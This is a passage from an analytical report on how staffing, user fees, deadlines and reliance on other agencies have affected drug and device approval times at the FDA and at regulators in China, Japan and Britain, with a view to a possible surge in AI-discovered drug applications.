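| De Novo, 2024 | 124 | 129 | 253 |

The PMA rows exclude the few applications that went to an outside panel, and the De Novo rows combine data from five of the eight device offices. A few applications from 2024 were still undecided. Each figure is rounded separately.

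Companies account for nearly half of the total time on every route, but how long they take depends on what the FDA asks for, so they aren't necessarily responsible for half of the delay. An overloaded FDA office could even improve its own figures by sending companies more questions. But even if the FDA answered instantly, the average 510(k) would still include about two months of company time.

FDA reviewers often finish device reviews just before the deadline. The goal for a 510(k) is 90 days with the agency, and at least two in five of those received in 2024 got a decision between day 85 and day 90. For PMAs, where the usual goal is 180 days, at least two in five decisions came between day 178 and day 180. Drug reviews follow the same pattern, and it is equally hard to interpret in both cases.

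The agency can meet nearly all its own deadlines while the total wait grows. The FDA's *Performance Report to Congress Medical Device User Fee Amendments FY 2025* also gives the average total time, for which the agency and the industry share responsibility. The 510(k)s received in fiscal year 2023 took 127 days, one day better than the goal. Those received in 2024 took 139 days against a goal of 124, even though the FDA decided 99% of them within its 90 days. PMAs received in 2023 took 302 days, and the goal was 290. (These totals differ from the table because they cover a second FDA centre and follow a formula in the fee agreement.)

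The review clock is also less informative than it looks, because it starts only when the FDA accepts a submission as complete and because a decision need not be favourable. The agency turned away about 21% of 510(k)s at that first check in 2023 and 5% in 2024. Of the 48 De Novo decisions in the 2024 row, 18 granted the request, and the others were refusals, withdrawals or deletions.

Reviews have recently taken longer. In the first half of 2026, the average PMA took nearly 599 days, compared with about 402 the year before, and the average 510(k) took about 156, according to figures from the investment bank BTIG (MedTech Dive, 2026). The PMA average covers only 23 approvals, and a few very slow ones pushed it up, so the 510(k) figure is the better guide to the general trend. The draft of the next fee agreement would change the targets little. It sets a total of 285 days for PMAs and lowers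 the 510(k) goal from 128 to 112 days between 2028 and 2032 (MedTech Dive, 2026).

These waits are short by drug standards, but they can be a large share of the time it takes to bring a device to market. If a company developed a device in six months and needed no clinical trial, a 143-day 510(k) review would make up about 44% of the total time.

### Generic drugs

Generic drugs went through a similar change two decades after new ones. When Congress introduced user fees for them in 2012, the FDA had more than 2,000 applications waiting, and approval usually took over two years. The agency now aims to give a first answer on a standard generic application within ten months.

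Federal auditors found in 2019 that only 12% of the generic drug applications the FDA reviewed in fiscal years 2015 to 2017 were approved in the first review cycle. With a rate that low, the time to a first decision is a poor guide to when patients will get the cheaper drug, and much of the reviewers' work is rereading the same applications.

### Other agencies

By the 2000s the drug lag had reversed. In a 2012 paper in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Downing and colleagues compared approval times for new medicines approved between 2001 and 2010. The median was 322 days at the FDA, 366 at the EMA and 393 at Health Canada. Of the medicines approved in both the United States and Europe, 64% reached the American market first.

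The Centre for Innovation in Regulatory Science, a research group in London, compares approval times at six agencies each year. In its figures for the early 2020s, the median was typically less than a year at the FDA and Japan's agency, and about fourteen months at the EMA.

Such rankings reflect procedure as well as staffing. The EMA has 210 days for its assessment, but it stops the clock while the company answers questions, and the European Commission must then issue the legal decision. Japan's targets of twelve months for standard drugs and nine for priority ones include the time companies take to answer questions, while the 150-day target for Britain's national route excludes it. The mix of drugs also differs. American Action Forum points out that in recent years far more new drugs have reached the American market through expedited programmes than through standard review, which lowers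 the FDA's median. A country with a fast agency can still get drugs late if companies apply there last.

### Review time beside trial time

Trials can take as long as eight or nine years, according to American Action Forum. OpenAI cites an average of 89.8 months. At that length, the wait for approval is now about a tenth of the time from the first human test to the market. The median approval time in 1979 to 1986 was 27 months, which would have been 23% of the total if trials had been equally long then.

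The largest time savings from faster review have probably already happened, at least for drugs approved on the first attempt. Review time has fallen by 15 months, from 27 to 12, so even an instant decision could save only another 12. In 2025 the FDA began offering some companies a voucher that promises a decision in as little as one or two months. For a standard drug, that would remove about a tenth of the time from first human test to market. For a drug that needs two or three review cycles, better applications and earlier inspections could save more time than a faster first review.

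### Why the times changed

The fall in approval times after 1992 does not by itself show that extra reviewers caused it, because the law that gave the FDA money for staff also imposed deadlines. The kinds of drugs under review were changing too, with more treatments for AIDS and other life-threatening diseases on the priority track. Berndt and colleagues found that approval times had already been falling by about 1.7% a year before the first fee act. Assuming that trend would otherwise have continued, they attribute roughly two thirds of the later decline to the fee acts. Even if they are right, the estimate is for the acts as a whole, and a regulator that hired as many reviewers without accepting deadlines might have had a different result.

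## What happened in the United States when reviewers were added

The FDA had the equivalent of 1,277 full-time staff working on new drug applications in 1992 and 2,503 in 2004, according to its white paper *Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA)*, published before a renewal of the fee law. Over roughly the same years, average approval times fell by ten months or more. Researchers have used several methods to estimate how much of the fall the extra staff caused, and their answers conflict.

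### Months saved per hundred staff

The most direct estimate comes from Carpenter, Chernew and Smith (2003). They related approval times for 843 new drug applications submitted between 1977 and 2000 to the FDA's staffing and each company's characteristics. Approval took 3.3 months less for every 100 additional staff. The amount of money for staff also seemed to matter much more than whether it came from industry fees, which critics at the time suspected were making the FDA rush.

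This result cannot be extrapolated linearly very far. At the same rate, about 300 more staff would cut a ten-month review to zero. The extrapolation fails even for the years around the study. The FDA added 1,226 people between 1992 and 2004, which should have taken 40 months off an approval time that averaged only 28 months before the first fee act.

A narrower count of staff gives a more plausible result. Olson (2002), in *How Have User Fees Affected FDA*, counts everyone in the FDA's drugs centre, which grew from 1,408 full-time equivalents in 1992 to 1,780 in 2000. If every hundred additional staff cut approval time by 3.3 months, the 372 added would have cut it by 12 months. That is almost exactly how much the mean approval time fell between 1987–1992 and the period of the second fee act. The estimate may therefore describe the 1990s well, but it is hard to apply to another period without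 knowing which staff to count.

Later hires would also be expected to save less time, because much of the approval time in a slow agency is waiting, which extra reviewers can remove by starting on applications sooner. Once applications no longer wait, extra reviewers can only speed up the reading, and a second statistician doesn't halve the time needed to understand a trial. If this explains the result, hiring would do little to shorten the average review today, but it could again save months per hundred staff if a surge of applications created a new queue.

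Extra work also took up some of the new capacity. According to the FDA's white paper, total staff nearly doubled between fiscal years 1993 and 2004, but original applications rose by more than 50%, so staff per application grew by only about 30%. Applications to add a new use to an existing drug rose by more than 80%. Companies' requests for the FDA to assess a trial plan in advance increased almost fivefold in five years, and by 2004 the agency was meeting with companies about nine times every working day.

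### Removing the earlier trend

Berndt and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the fee acts from the decline in approval times that was already under way before 1992, but they did not measure staffing.

Their regression predicts the logarithm of each drug's approval time. Leaving out the other characteristics, it looks like this:

log(approval time) = constant − 0.017 × (years since 1979) − 0.081 × (years since 1992, if filed under the first act) − 0.037 × (years since 1992, if filed under the second act)

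The first coefficient is the underlying decline of 1.7% a year, and the other two are the additional yearly declines under each act. The regression also adjusts for the kind of disease, the length of clinical development, whether the company was American, and whether the drug had priority review or treated a rare disease. Priority drugs took 61% as long as otherwise similar standard drugs.

Berndt and colleagues predicted what would have happened without the acts by setting the two fee-act terms to zero and letting the 1.7% trend continue. The table gives the results for a drug with average characteristics.

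| | 1991 | 1997 | 2002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the fee acts | 24.2 months | 14.9 months | 14.2 months |
| Without them | 24.2 months | 22.3 months | 20.4 months |
| Time saved | 0 | 7.4 months | 6.2 months |

By this estimate, the acts therefore account for 6.2 months, or 62%, of the ten-month fall in approval times between 1991 and 2002. (The predicted fall from 24.2 to 20.4 months is about 16%, as in the paper's main text. The 6% in its abstract is an error.) The full saving had appeared by 1997. It then shrank slightly, because actual approval times barely changed while the assumed trend kept falling.

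The regression also shows a jump from 14.8 months in 1997 to 17.6 in 1998, probably partly because of the form of the equation. Both fee-act terms count years from 1992, so the second can only represent an effect that grows steadily from zero in that year, even though the first act had already produced most of the effect. If the effect had levelled off, this equation would still show a jump in 1998 followed by a decline. Olson's yearly averages, which group drugs by approval date, were at their lowest around then, below 12 months.

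The 62% is much less certain than it looks. The trend of 1.7% a year has a standard error of 0.8 points, so anything from 0.1% to 3.3% would fit the data. By a rough calculation, the acts could account for anywhere from about a third to nearly all of the fall. Berndt and colleagues also tried four versions of the regression that allowed for periods when the FDA had no confirmed commissioner. In three, the earlier trend disappeared and the estimated effect of the acts became much larger. They distrusted these results, with good reason. A slow review is more likely to overlap with a vacancy, so a vacancy can appear to cause delay when it does not.

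Another weakness is that the data include only approved drugs. An application from September 2002 could enter the dataset only if the FDA approved it by May 2004, about 20 months later, so reviews in the last years look faster than they were. Carpenter, Feinstein and colleagues (2004), in *Why Do Bigger Firms Receive Faster Drug Approvals*, argue that leaving out unapproved drugs almost certainly misleads. They collected data on 867 drugs, 37% of them unapproved, and found that big companies' advantage in approval time was larger when they included the unapproved drugs. Their method assumes that every unapproved drug might still be approved, which they admit is unrealistic.

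### Staff, money and deadlines together

In 1992 FDA commissioner David Kessler promised Congress in a letter that the agency would meet the new review goals if the fee law passed. The industry had opposed earlier proposals for user fees, and supported this one mainly because of these goals. The FDA also had to report its performance every year, and it risked losing the fees at the five-year renewal if it fell short. It is very hard to separate the effect of these pressures from the effect of extra staff using a regression on approval times.

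Staffing changed before 1992 without new deadlines, so those years give some evidence of the effect of staffing alone. Olson compared staff numbers and mean approval times from 1971 onwards and found that, before the fees, the drugs centre took longer to approve drugs when it had more people. Congress had also raised the FDA's budget several times with little effect on speed. After 1992, approval times fell as staff numbers rose.

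Olson then estimated yearly mean approval times from 1971 to 1998, controlling for the FDA's resources and the number of applications. Approval was still 34 to 35% faster after the reform. On this evidence, the deadlines and the threat of losing the fees changed how the agency worked, and more money alone would not have had the same effect.

Olson's 34 to 35% is surprisingly close to the total effect that Berndt and colleagues found. Their estimates, which include the effect of the extra staff, imply that the acts made approval about 33% faster in 1997 and 30% faster in 2002. If Olson's figure excludes that effect, then the extra staff did not speed up approval, which is hard to believe and directly contradicts Carpenter, Chernew and Smith.

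A more likely explanation is that 28 yearly averages cannot separate the effects of changes that happened together. The early data are also ambiguous because Congress may have added staff in response to slow reviews, or because applications were becoming longer and harder. The drugs centre also had other work, such as reviewing generics, so some of its new employees may never have handled a new drug application.

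*Regulatory Reform and Bureaucratic Responsiveness to Firms* (Olson, 2000) provides better evidence that the deadlines helped speed up approvals. The gains were especially large for the most novel drugs, which had the shortest deadlines, whereas extra staff alone might have sped up all drugs to a similar degree. Before the reform, larger companies and those with more FDA experience got faster approvals, and heart, pain and nervous-system drugs waited longer. These differences had disappeared among drugs approved from 1993 to 1995. The comparison covers only three years on each side, but the pattern is difficult to explain by extra staff alone.

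Deadlines alone had also failed. The old 180-day limit came with no extra money and no penalty for missing it. The most plausible reading of the whole record is that staff and deadlines each made the other effective. Before 1992, FDA officials had strong reasons to keep looking for problems, because approving a harmful drug could do lasting damage to the agency's reputation and a delay usually did not. Extra staff could then mean more questions, unless a deadline gave them a reason to finish.

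Many FDA reviewers thought they had too little time for reviews even after the agency added staff. In *FDA's Review Process for New Drug Applications* (2003), the HHS Office of Inspector General, which audits the FDA's parent department, reported that fees had paid for about 700 additional drug-review employees in ten years. Yet 58% of the reviewers who answered its survey thought six months was too short for a priority review, and 25% thought ten months was too short for a standard one. Among respondents with at least five years at the agency, 40% said the process had become worse at allowing in-depth, science-based review. Fewer than half of the reviewers replied, and dissatisfied reviewers may have been more likely to do so. The inspectors had no evidence of a danger to public health, but they had not looked for any.

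The survey suggests that the FDA used its additional capacity for speed and new duties and kept little in reserve for a future surge. Managers had little flexibility to move staff when work increased. Advisory committee meetings on new drugs fell from 40 in 1998 to 23 in 2001, partly because there were fewer applications and partly because managers had little time to hold them. In another FDA survey, half of the reviewers who replied named workload as a reason to consider leaving.

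The FDA also approved more new molecular entities, up from 170 between 1985 and 1992 to 259 in the following eight years. Part of that increase may have come from clearing old applications, which can happen only once. Approvals peaked at 53 in 1996 and then fell, although the centre still had more staff than before the reform.

### What the faster approvals were worth

*Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2008) used American drug sales and the FDA's review and withdrawal times to estimate the value of the time saved. When a drug arrives earlier, its maker sells it for longer under patent and patients can use it sooner. Producers gained between $7 billion and $11 billion. Consumers gained between $7 billion and $20 billion, depending on the market power assumed for patent holders. The total gain was $14 billion to $31 billion.

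By comparison, companies paid about $724 million in fees from 1993 to 2000, based on the sum of Olson's yearly figures. The periods and price levels may not match exactly, but the fees would still look worthwhile even if the estimated benefit were several times too high.

Philipson and colleagues also expressed the gain as 140,000 to 310,000 life-years. Dividing the dollar gain by the life-years gives $100,000 at both ends of the range, so the figure is the economic gain converted at a fixed rate, not a count of patients who lived longer. It includes drug companies' profits; the consumers' part alone would be 70,000 to 200,000 life-years.

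They compared this with a loss of at most about 56,000 life-years from drugs that companies submitted under the first two acts and that later left the market for safety reasons. The estimate assumes that the acts caused all of these withdrawals and that the drugs helped nobody. Both assumptions exaggerate the harm. But the estimate also relied on reports of side effects that doctors, patients and companies chose to send to the FDA. Many deaths never appear in such reports, so the true loss could be more than 56,000 life-years.

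*Is the Food and Drug Administration Safe and Effective* (Philipson and Sun, 2007) puts the calculation in dollars, with a gain of $18 billion to $31 billion and a safety cost of at most $5.6 billion to $16.6 billion. With the smallest gain and the largest cost, the acts' net benefit is only $1.4 billion. In any version, the calculation values the whole package of staff, money and deadlines, so it can't be divided by the number of new employees to find what another reviewer would be worth.

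### Devices after 2002

Congress extended user fees to medical devices in 2002, and the results were poor at first. GAO found that the FDA's own review time fell slightly between fiscal years 2003 and 2010, but the average time to a final decision on a 510(k) rose from 100 days in 2005 to 161 days in 2010. The FDA's review time excludes the time companies take to answer questions. For premarket approval applications (PMAs), GAO reported that the FDA met its goals for ordinary applications in four of the seven years that had goals, and for expedited applications in only two.

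Eric Sun, a physician and economist who had worked with Philipson on the drug studies, asked the same question about devices in *Effects of the Medical Device User Fee and Modernization Act* and got the opposite answer. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute that is often critical of regulation, published the paper. Device review times fell by 8% a year for PMAs and 4.5% a year for 510(k)s between 1991 and 2002, before the fees. They fell much more slowly afterwards, and Sun concluded that the fees had not achieved their purpose.

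The contrast with drugs comes partly from the earlier trends. Review times for new drugs had been falling by only 1.7% a year, a pace the fee acts could easily beat. Device review times had been falling by 8% a year, which over eleven years removes about 60% of the original time, and no agency can keep that up for long. Without the fees, device reviews might have stopped getting faster or even slowed down. Sun's result is therefore weak evidence that the fees failed. The drug estimate calls for similar caution because it also assumes that an old trend would have continued. GAO's figures are harder to explain this way, because the time to a decision rose.

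### Generic drugs after 2012

The closest American precedent for a surge in applications is generic drugs, where new staff inherited a large backlog. By March 2012, the median review time had reached about 31 months, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Generic Drugs and GDUFA Reauthorization*. The FDA's resources had not kept up with the number of applications, and it had more foreign factories to inspect.

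From October 2012, generic drug companies paid the FDA about $300 million a year in fees. The FDA's *Implementation of the Generic Drug User Fee Amendments of 2012 (GDUFA)* explains that the agency and the industry set performance goals only for the later years of the five-year programme, because the FDA first had to hire, reorganise and catch up. The programme started with 2,866 pending applications and 1,882 pending requests to change products already approved. By the time of the first annual report, the FDA had given a first answer to 868 of the applications, or 30% (RAPS, 2014).

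Janet Woodcock, who ran the FDA's drugs centre, later told senators that more than 90% of a backlog of about 6,000 applications had received some kind of review or communication. The 6,000 probably includes applications that arrived after the fees began. RAPS reported that Woodcock expected the agency to catch up fully by the 2017 renewal. GAO's *Generic Drug User Fees* also reports that the FDA completed first reviews faster.

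The industry saw little of this reach the market. *Statement by David Gaugh, Senior Vice President, Sciences and Regulatory Affairs, GPhA* gives median approval times of 30 months in 2011, 36 in fiscal year 2013 and an estimated 42 in 2014, with 48 expected after that. GPhA, the generic manufacturers' trade association, wanted approvals as well as first answers.

Both accounts can be correct. A median approval time includes only drugs that the agency has approved. An application submitted in 2010 doesn't affect the median until the FDA approves it; if that happens in 2014, it adds an entry of 48 months. An agency that works through its oldest applications will therefore report longer approval times while it catches up, so the rising median doesn't establish that the fees failed. But the FDA often refused applications in the first review cycle, and many of these older ones needed another review.

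Even with $300 million a year, the FDA expected to need about five years to catch up on generic drug applications. That delay is the most useful figure here for thinking about an AI-driven surge. It is longer than the two or four years assumed in the earlier hiring examples, although the generic programme had to clear an old backlog as well as handle new work. Generic applications are also simpler than those for new drugs, because the maker mainly has to show that its product matches an existing one.

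### Earlier advice instead of faster review

The fee acts shortened the last stage of development, but Berndt and colleagues found no appreciable effect on how long the trials before it took. In 2012, Congress tried to shorten those trials by creating the Breakthrough Therapy designation for drugs that treat serious conditions and have early evidence of a substantial improvement over existing treatments. Companies usually ask for it around the end of Phase 1 or 2. Senior FDA managers then help them plan the remaining trials, for example by advising which patients to enrol, what to measure and whether a control group is necessary. The FDA received no additional money for the programme, and the legal standard for approval stayed the same.

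A simple comparison would overstate the programme's effect, because the FDA gives the designation to promising drugs that might have moved quickly anyway. Chandra, Kao and colleagues (2022), in *Regulatory Incentives for Innovation*, tried to correct for this by matching designated drugs with pre-2012 drugs that shared their main features, and doing the same for drugs without the designation. They then compared how much development time had changed in the two groups, so that any general change in trial speed would cancel out.

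Designated drugs spent 23% less time in clinical development. They averaged 32.9 months in the last phase of trials, and 23% of that is about seven and a half months, somewhat more than the 6.2 months that Berndt and colleagues credited to the fee acts in 2002. Less experienced companies benefited most, and designated drugs had less complex trials, which fits the idea that advice helped companies avoid unnecessary work. Chandra and colleagues found no increase in side-effect reports per patient.

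The 23% figure is too high if the matching didn't fully account for differences in how well the drugs work. The FDA saw early trial results when it chose these drugs, and two drugs of the same molecule type for the same disease can differ greatly in effectiveness. A drug with a large effect needs a smaller trial.

The missing budget also makes the estimate less reliable. Senior managers who spent more time on breakthrough drugs had less time for other work. If other companies waited longer for advice as a result, the comparison group became slower, and the designated drugs' advantage would overstate the gain to patients as a whole. The programme is therefore good evidence that an hour of expert attention can be worth more during the trials than after them, but much weaker evidence of what would happen if every company asked for the same attention. Many more companies might ask for it if AI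 multiplied the number of promising candidates.

Woodcock has raised a similar objection to the FDA's new vouchers for very fast review. In Bloomberg Law's *Former FDA Drug Chief Warns About Focus on Speed in Voucher Plan*, Woodcock said the burden fell on review staff and thought the plan probably penalised all other applications. At least 18 products had received a voucher by then. A team can drop its other work for 18 products, but not for most of its applications.

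## What happened when China, Japan and Britain changed their review capacity

China's drug regulator had nearly 22,000 applications waiting in September 2015, several times the FDA's generic-drug backlog. It worked through most of them in a little over two years. Japan roughly tripled its drug agency's staff over a decade and almost caught up with the FDA on review time, but companies still bring many drugs to Japan late or not at all. Britain's regulator lost experienced assessors and slowed down while trial applications were falling.

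### China's queue

China's regulator is now the National Medical Products Administration, and its Center for Drug Evaluation does the reviews. *Improving Regulation for Innovation* (Jia, Ma and colleagues, 2023) reports that the regulator received 8,868 applications in 2014 and completed 5,261, which left 18,597 waiting. The backlog peaked at nearly 22,000, according to the center's official annual report, *2018年度药品审评报告* (2019). At the 2014 pace, the staff would have needed more than four years to clear the peak backlog, even if no company had filed anything new.

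The centre was small for its workload. In China Daily's *Backlog in drug approvals reduced* (2016), Li Jinju, an official at the regulator, said that before 2015 the centre had 130 staff, 80 of them specialists in drug evaluation, for about 10,000 applications a year. Japan had 700 people in a similar department. Many of the Chinese applications were also poor, which critics blamed on low fees and light penalties. According to RAPS's *China works to reduce massive backlog*, most of the applications in the queue were for generics, so new drugs were waiting among thousands of copies of old ones.

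The government changed several things in quick succession:

- In July 2015 the regulator ordered companies to check the trial data behind 1,622 pending applications, and let them withdraw any that they doubted.
- In August 2015 the State Council, China's cabinet, ordered a general reform of drug review, which Song, Sang and colleagues (2019), in *China's reform of the regulatory system for medical products and its impact*, treat as the starting point for everything that followed. The regulator raised its fees and began to hire.
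- From December 2015 it no longer required permission for studies that compare a generic with the original, and asked companies only to notify it.
- In 2016 it introduced priority review for drugs of clear medical value.
- In 2018 it adopted a rule that lets a trial start if the centre does not object in time.

Taylor (2015), in *Asia Regulatory Roundup*, reported a first recruitment round of 69 people. By 2018 the centre had about 800 reviewers, up from around 70 at the start of the reform. Company fees helped pay for them, including 192,000 yuan (about $30,000) to apply for a trial of a new drug. The FDA charges no such fee for INDs.

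Hiring this quickly caused problems. The centre admitted in its report for 2018 that the mix of skills still didn't fit the reform and that reviewers' abilities urgently needed to improve. Many recruits had worked for drug companies, and the centre had to check whether its staff and their close relatives held shares or paid positions in the industry.

### What cleared the queue

By the end of 2018, only 3,440 applications were waiting. The table shows how the flow of applications changed. Its 2025 figures come from Caixin's *Beijing Fast-Tracks Novel Drugs as Medical Approvals Surge* (2026). The comparison is rough because the categories of application changed.

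| | 2014 | 2018 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications received | 8,868 | 7,336 | 20,149 |
| Applications completed | 5,261 | 9,796 | 19,375 |

The order to check trial data removed fewer applications than its reputation suggests. Chen, Chen and Chen (2021), in *The appearance and increase in the quantity and proportion*, report that more than 80% of sponsors withdrew within about four months. They had good reason to withdraw, because a company that went ahead and was caught with false data could not file any applications for three years. If the 80% applies to the 1,622 listed applications, about 1,300 left the queue, equal to 6% of its peak size.

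The order probably did more by discouraging new filings, along with the higher fees and the notification rule. Applications that needed a technical review rose by 47% in 2018 to 5,574, which implies only about 3,800 in 2017. If the old staff had kept completing 5,261 a year while 3,800 arrived, the queue would have fallen by about 1,500 a year and taken some 15 years to clear. If applications had instead kept arriving at the 2014 rate, the enlarged centre's 2018 output would have cut the queue by fewer than 1,000 a year, though the centre could perhaps have done more, since it had little left to clear by 2018. So the quick recovery seems to have needed both more reviewers and fewer applications. An agency facing a surge from AI might get more reviewers without a fall in applications.

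The number of completed applications also somewhat overstates the centre's progress. Of the 2,353 applications for chemical generics that it completed in 2018, it approved 1,038 and recommended refusing 115. The other 1,200 were in a category that covers withdrawals, transfers and applications for which the company still had to supply more material. The figure of 3,440 likewise leaves out applications waiting for a company's reply. Some of the backlog had therefore moved from the regulator to the applicants.

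The number of reviewers grew about tenfold while output did not quite double, so completions per reviewer fell from roughly 75 a year to 12. Seventy-five was surely too many to review properly, and some of the 800 reviewers were still learning. The centre had also taken on more work outside formal reviews. Companies requested 1,982 meetings in 2018, up from 840 in 2017, and the centre held 322 and answered the other requests in writing.

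### Trials that start unless the regulator objects

Before the reform, a company waited about 500 days for permission to start a trial in China. By 2021 the average was below 100 days. Under the 2018 rule, a company may begin its trial if the centre does not object within 60 working days. The FDA's 30-day limit for investigational new drug applications (INDs) works the same way.

The rule came too late to have cleared the queue. Waits started to fall in 2015, and *Trends and Characteristics of New Drug Approvals in China, 2011–2021* (Su, Liu and colleagues, 2022) dates the end of the backlog to the close of 2017. By then the regulator had most of the staff it needed to comply with such a rule. The rule mainly stopped long waits from coming back.

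Jia and colleagues argue that America's version of the rule makes a backlog of trial applications impossible. They are right about the waiting time, but an overloaded agency could meet this deadline, like any other, by checking less or halting more trials. In China's first months under the rule, the centre processed 157 applications. It let 148 proceed and halted eight, and the company withdrew the other one. Finding out whether the centre was coping with a heavier load would require looking at the share of trials it halted and at harm to volunteers.

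### Marketing approvals in China

Su and colleagues found that the median approval time for new drugs rose from 22.1 months for those approved in 2011–2013 to 31.5 months in 2014–2016, then fell to 15.4 months in 2017–2021. Part of the rise may have come from approving old applications, as with American generics. Su and colleagues also blame extra administrative steps that the regulator introduced in 2014 and scrapped in 2017.

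The later improvement went mostly to drugs in the faster review routes. In 2017–2021, priority drugs took a median of 14.4 months, and foreign drugs on a list of urgently needed medicines took 9.6. Drugs with neither status took 22.1 months, the same as the median for all drugs before the reform. That comparison isn't exact, because the pre-reform group included drugs that would later have qualified for priority. But about three quarters of the new drugs approved in 2017–2021 used one of the faster routes, so a good part of the gain came from choosing what to review first.

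Review was not the main delay for foreign drugs entering China. *Regulatory reforms and the impact on overseas new drug accessibility in China* (Tang and Yang, 2026) covers 361 of these drugs. The median review time fell from 532 days in 2010–2017 to 427 in 2018–2025, and the median delay behind FDA approval fell from 1,442 days to 1,188. Subtracting the entire 427-day review from the 1,188-day delay would still leave about two years. Drugs whose international trials included Chinese patients had a median delay of about 738 days, which suggests that trial location matters more than review speed.

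### More capacity, more applications

Shorter waits also seem to have encouraged companies to develop more drugs. Jia and colleagues compared 109 categories of drug whose waits fell by different amounts after the reform. For each additional 227 days cut from the wait for trial approval, a category had about two thirds more trial applications in 2018–2021. (The paper gives 51%, but that is the raw coefficient of a Poisson regression, which implies a 67% increase.) There was no such relationship before 2015. The share of these applications that led to a registered trial also rose from 61% to 79%, so companies were not just filing to reserve a place.

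The study does not separate the effect of the new staff from that of the reform's other changes. Health insurance is a rival explanation. Barwick, Xia and Xia (2026), in *From Free Rider to Innovator*, attribute 43% of the growth in China's cancer trials to changes in the list of drugs that public insurance pays for, and find only a minor role for other government policies. In a shorter account of their study, Jia, Ma and colleagues (2024) say that their result holds after allowing for changes to that list. But cancer is the largest field of Chinese research, and cancer drugs were among those whose waits fell most, so the effects of insurance and faster review are hard to separate in that field. The 67% is best read as an upper estimate of the effect of faster review.

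If even half of that effect is real, an agency that plans its hiring around current applications will hire too few people, because the added capacity will attract more applications.

China has so far kept up with rising applications. Cisema's *China’s CDE Releases 2025 Drug Evaluation Report* (2026) reports that trial applications rose by 13% in 2025 to 3,756 and new drug applications by 21% to 663. *China’s Clinical Trial Registrations Surpass 5,000 for First Time in 2025* (Wu, 2026) reports that companies registered 5,215 clinical trials that year, twice as many as in 2020. The Centre for Drug Evaluation (CDE) received 2.7 times as many applications in 2025 as in 2018 and completed twice as many. It completed 774 fewer than it received in 2025, a shortfall of less than 4%, so the old queue has not returned, but the centre has no obvious spare capacity. From 2023 to 2025 China approved more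 new cancer drugs than the FDA, though companies generally filed first in the United States for drugs that both agencies approved, according to RAPS's *China outpaces the US in cancer approvals, lags behind on first approvals*.

This is the best evidence that a regulator can absorb a large increase in applications. But it took seven years, and most of the growth was in generics, changes to existing products and other work that is easier than judging a new kind of drug.

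### Japan: fast reviews, late filings

Japan's Pharmaceuticals and Medical Devices Agency (PMDA) opened in 2004 with about 250 staff and had about 750 ten years later. In 2007 the government decided to add more than 200 reviewers within a few years. It wanted to eliminate Japan's delay behind the United States in getting new drugs, which it estimated at two and a half years. It attributed about one year of the delay to review and the rest to companies that developed or filed their drugs late. The PMDA's median approval time for a standard new drug then fell from about 22 months in fiscal year 2008 to less than a year by 2012. The agency also raised its fees and gave companies more advice before they filed, so, as in the United States, the faster approvals cannot be attributed to the added staff alone.

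Late filing has proved much harder to fix. *FDA first to global follow-on* (2026) covers cancer drugs that the FDA approved first through an expedited programme. For those that Japan later approved by its standard route, the median application reached the PMDA 367 days after it reached the FDA. The median review took 252 days in Japan and 168 in the United States, a difference that could be due to chance. If that 84-day difference is added to the filing gap, late filing makes up about four fifths of the delay. The filing gap is smaller for new drugs in general. *Strengthening the Use of International Collaborative Regulatory Assessments and Regulatory Alignment* (2025) gives a median of 71 days for Japan in 2022. But of 65 applications to the PMDA in fiscal year 2023, at least nine came more than five years after the American or European filing, according to *Trends in good laboratory practice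 studies submitted for the marketing authorization*.

These medians leave out drugs that companies never submit for approval, a problem Japanese researchers call "drug loss". *Approval lag and loss for biologic-device combination products* (2026) reports that, as of March 2023, 86 products had been approved in both the United States and the European Union but companies had not started developing them for Japan. Many of these originated at young biotechnology companies. Together with products for children or rare diseases, they made up 72 of the 86. A small company may lack the money or staff for a separate Japanese programme, and hiring more reviewers would not change that. Many companies that design drugs with AI are also young and small, so Japan could have a fast regulator and still miss much of what they produce.

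### Britain: capacity lost and partly rebuilt

Before Brexit, Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) did a large share of the EMA's assessments and earned fees for them. It lost that income when Britain left the EU, and planned a reorganisation that would cut hundreds of posts.

The MHRA lost its most experienced assessors and could not quickly replace them, and by 2022 its reviews of trial applications had slowed. *Association for Human Pharmacology in the Pharmaceutical Industry conference 2022* describes a survey of British units that run Phase 1 trials. The agency used to give its first response to an application within 15 days, but two thirds of the units reported that half of their 2022 applications had taken 30 days. The survey was small, and the units had an interest in complaining. But applications fell between September 2021 and September 2022, so a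 surge of work cannot explain the slowdown, and the loss of staff is the most likely cause.

It is less clear how much this hurt British research. Britain fell from fourth to tenth in a world ranking of clinical trial activity over six years, according to *A single harmonised pharmacy process to improve clinical trial set-up times*, which identifies overstretched hospital pharmacies as another bottleneck. Even a trial approved on time cannot start until the hospital's pharmacists have checked how they will store and prepare the drug. For marketing approvals, *Regulatory policy and pharmaceutical innovation in the United Kingdom after Brexit* concludes that public data from the first year of independence cannot show whether delays came from slow decisions by the regulator or late filing by companies.

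The MHRA announced that from September 2023 it was again assessing new trial applications within the legal time limits. It had recovered on trials within about a year of the worst complaints, partly because applications were not also rising. Its backlog of generic medicines lasted longer. *A mixed-methods evaluation of the quantitative and perceived impact of Brexit* notes that the government also pledged up to £121 million to improve commercial trials. That money was for the whole trial system, not only the regulator.

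### Using another agency's review

Britain also found a way to gain capacity without hiring. Under reliance, an agency bases its decision on another agency's assessment instead of repeating it. Since January 2024, a company with an approval from the FDA, the EMA, the PMDA or one of several other regulators can ask the MHRA to recognise it. The MHRA aims to decide straightforward cases in 60 days and harder ones in 110, compared with 150 for a full national review. Its staff still check that the product is the same and write a British label, but they can rely on the first agency's review of most of the trial data, which frees time for other work.

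China used a looser form of this when it agreed to accept foreign trial data for urgently needed drugs. Its first list had 48 drugs. By the end of 2018, companies had applied for approval of 17 of them and the regulator had approved ten. Chinese reviewers still made their own assessment, so the policy did more to spare patients a new trial than to reduce the reviewers' work.

Reliance saves the second agency time but doesn't necessarily get drugs to patients sooner. If a company waits twelve months for the FDA and then uses the 60-day British route, British patients get the drug about fourteen months after the first filing. If it had filed in both countries on the same day, a full British review could have taken five months plus the time the company spent answering questions. For most countries, the gap between filings is already the main reason for late approvals. In 2022, companies filed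 in Canada a median of 205 days after their first application anywhere, in Australia 229 days and in Switzerland 270.

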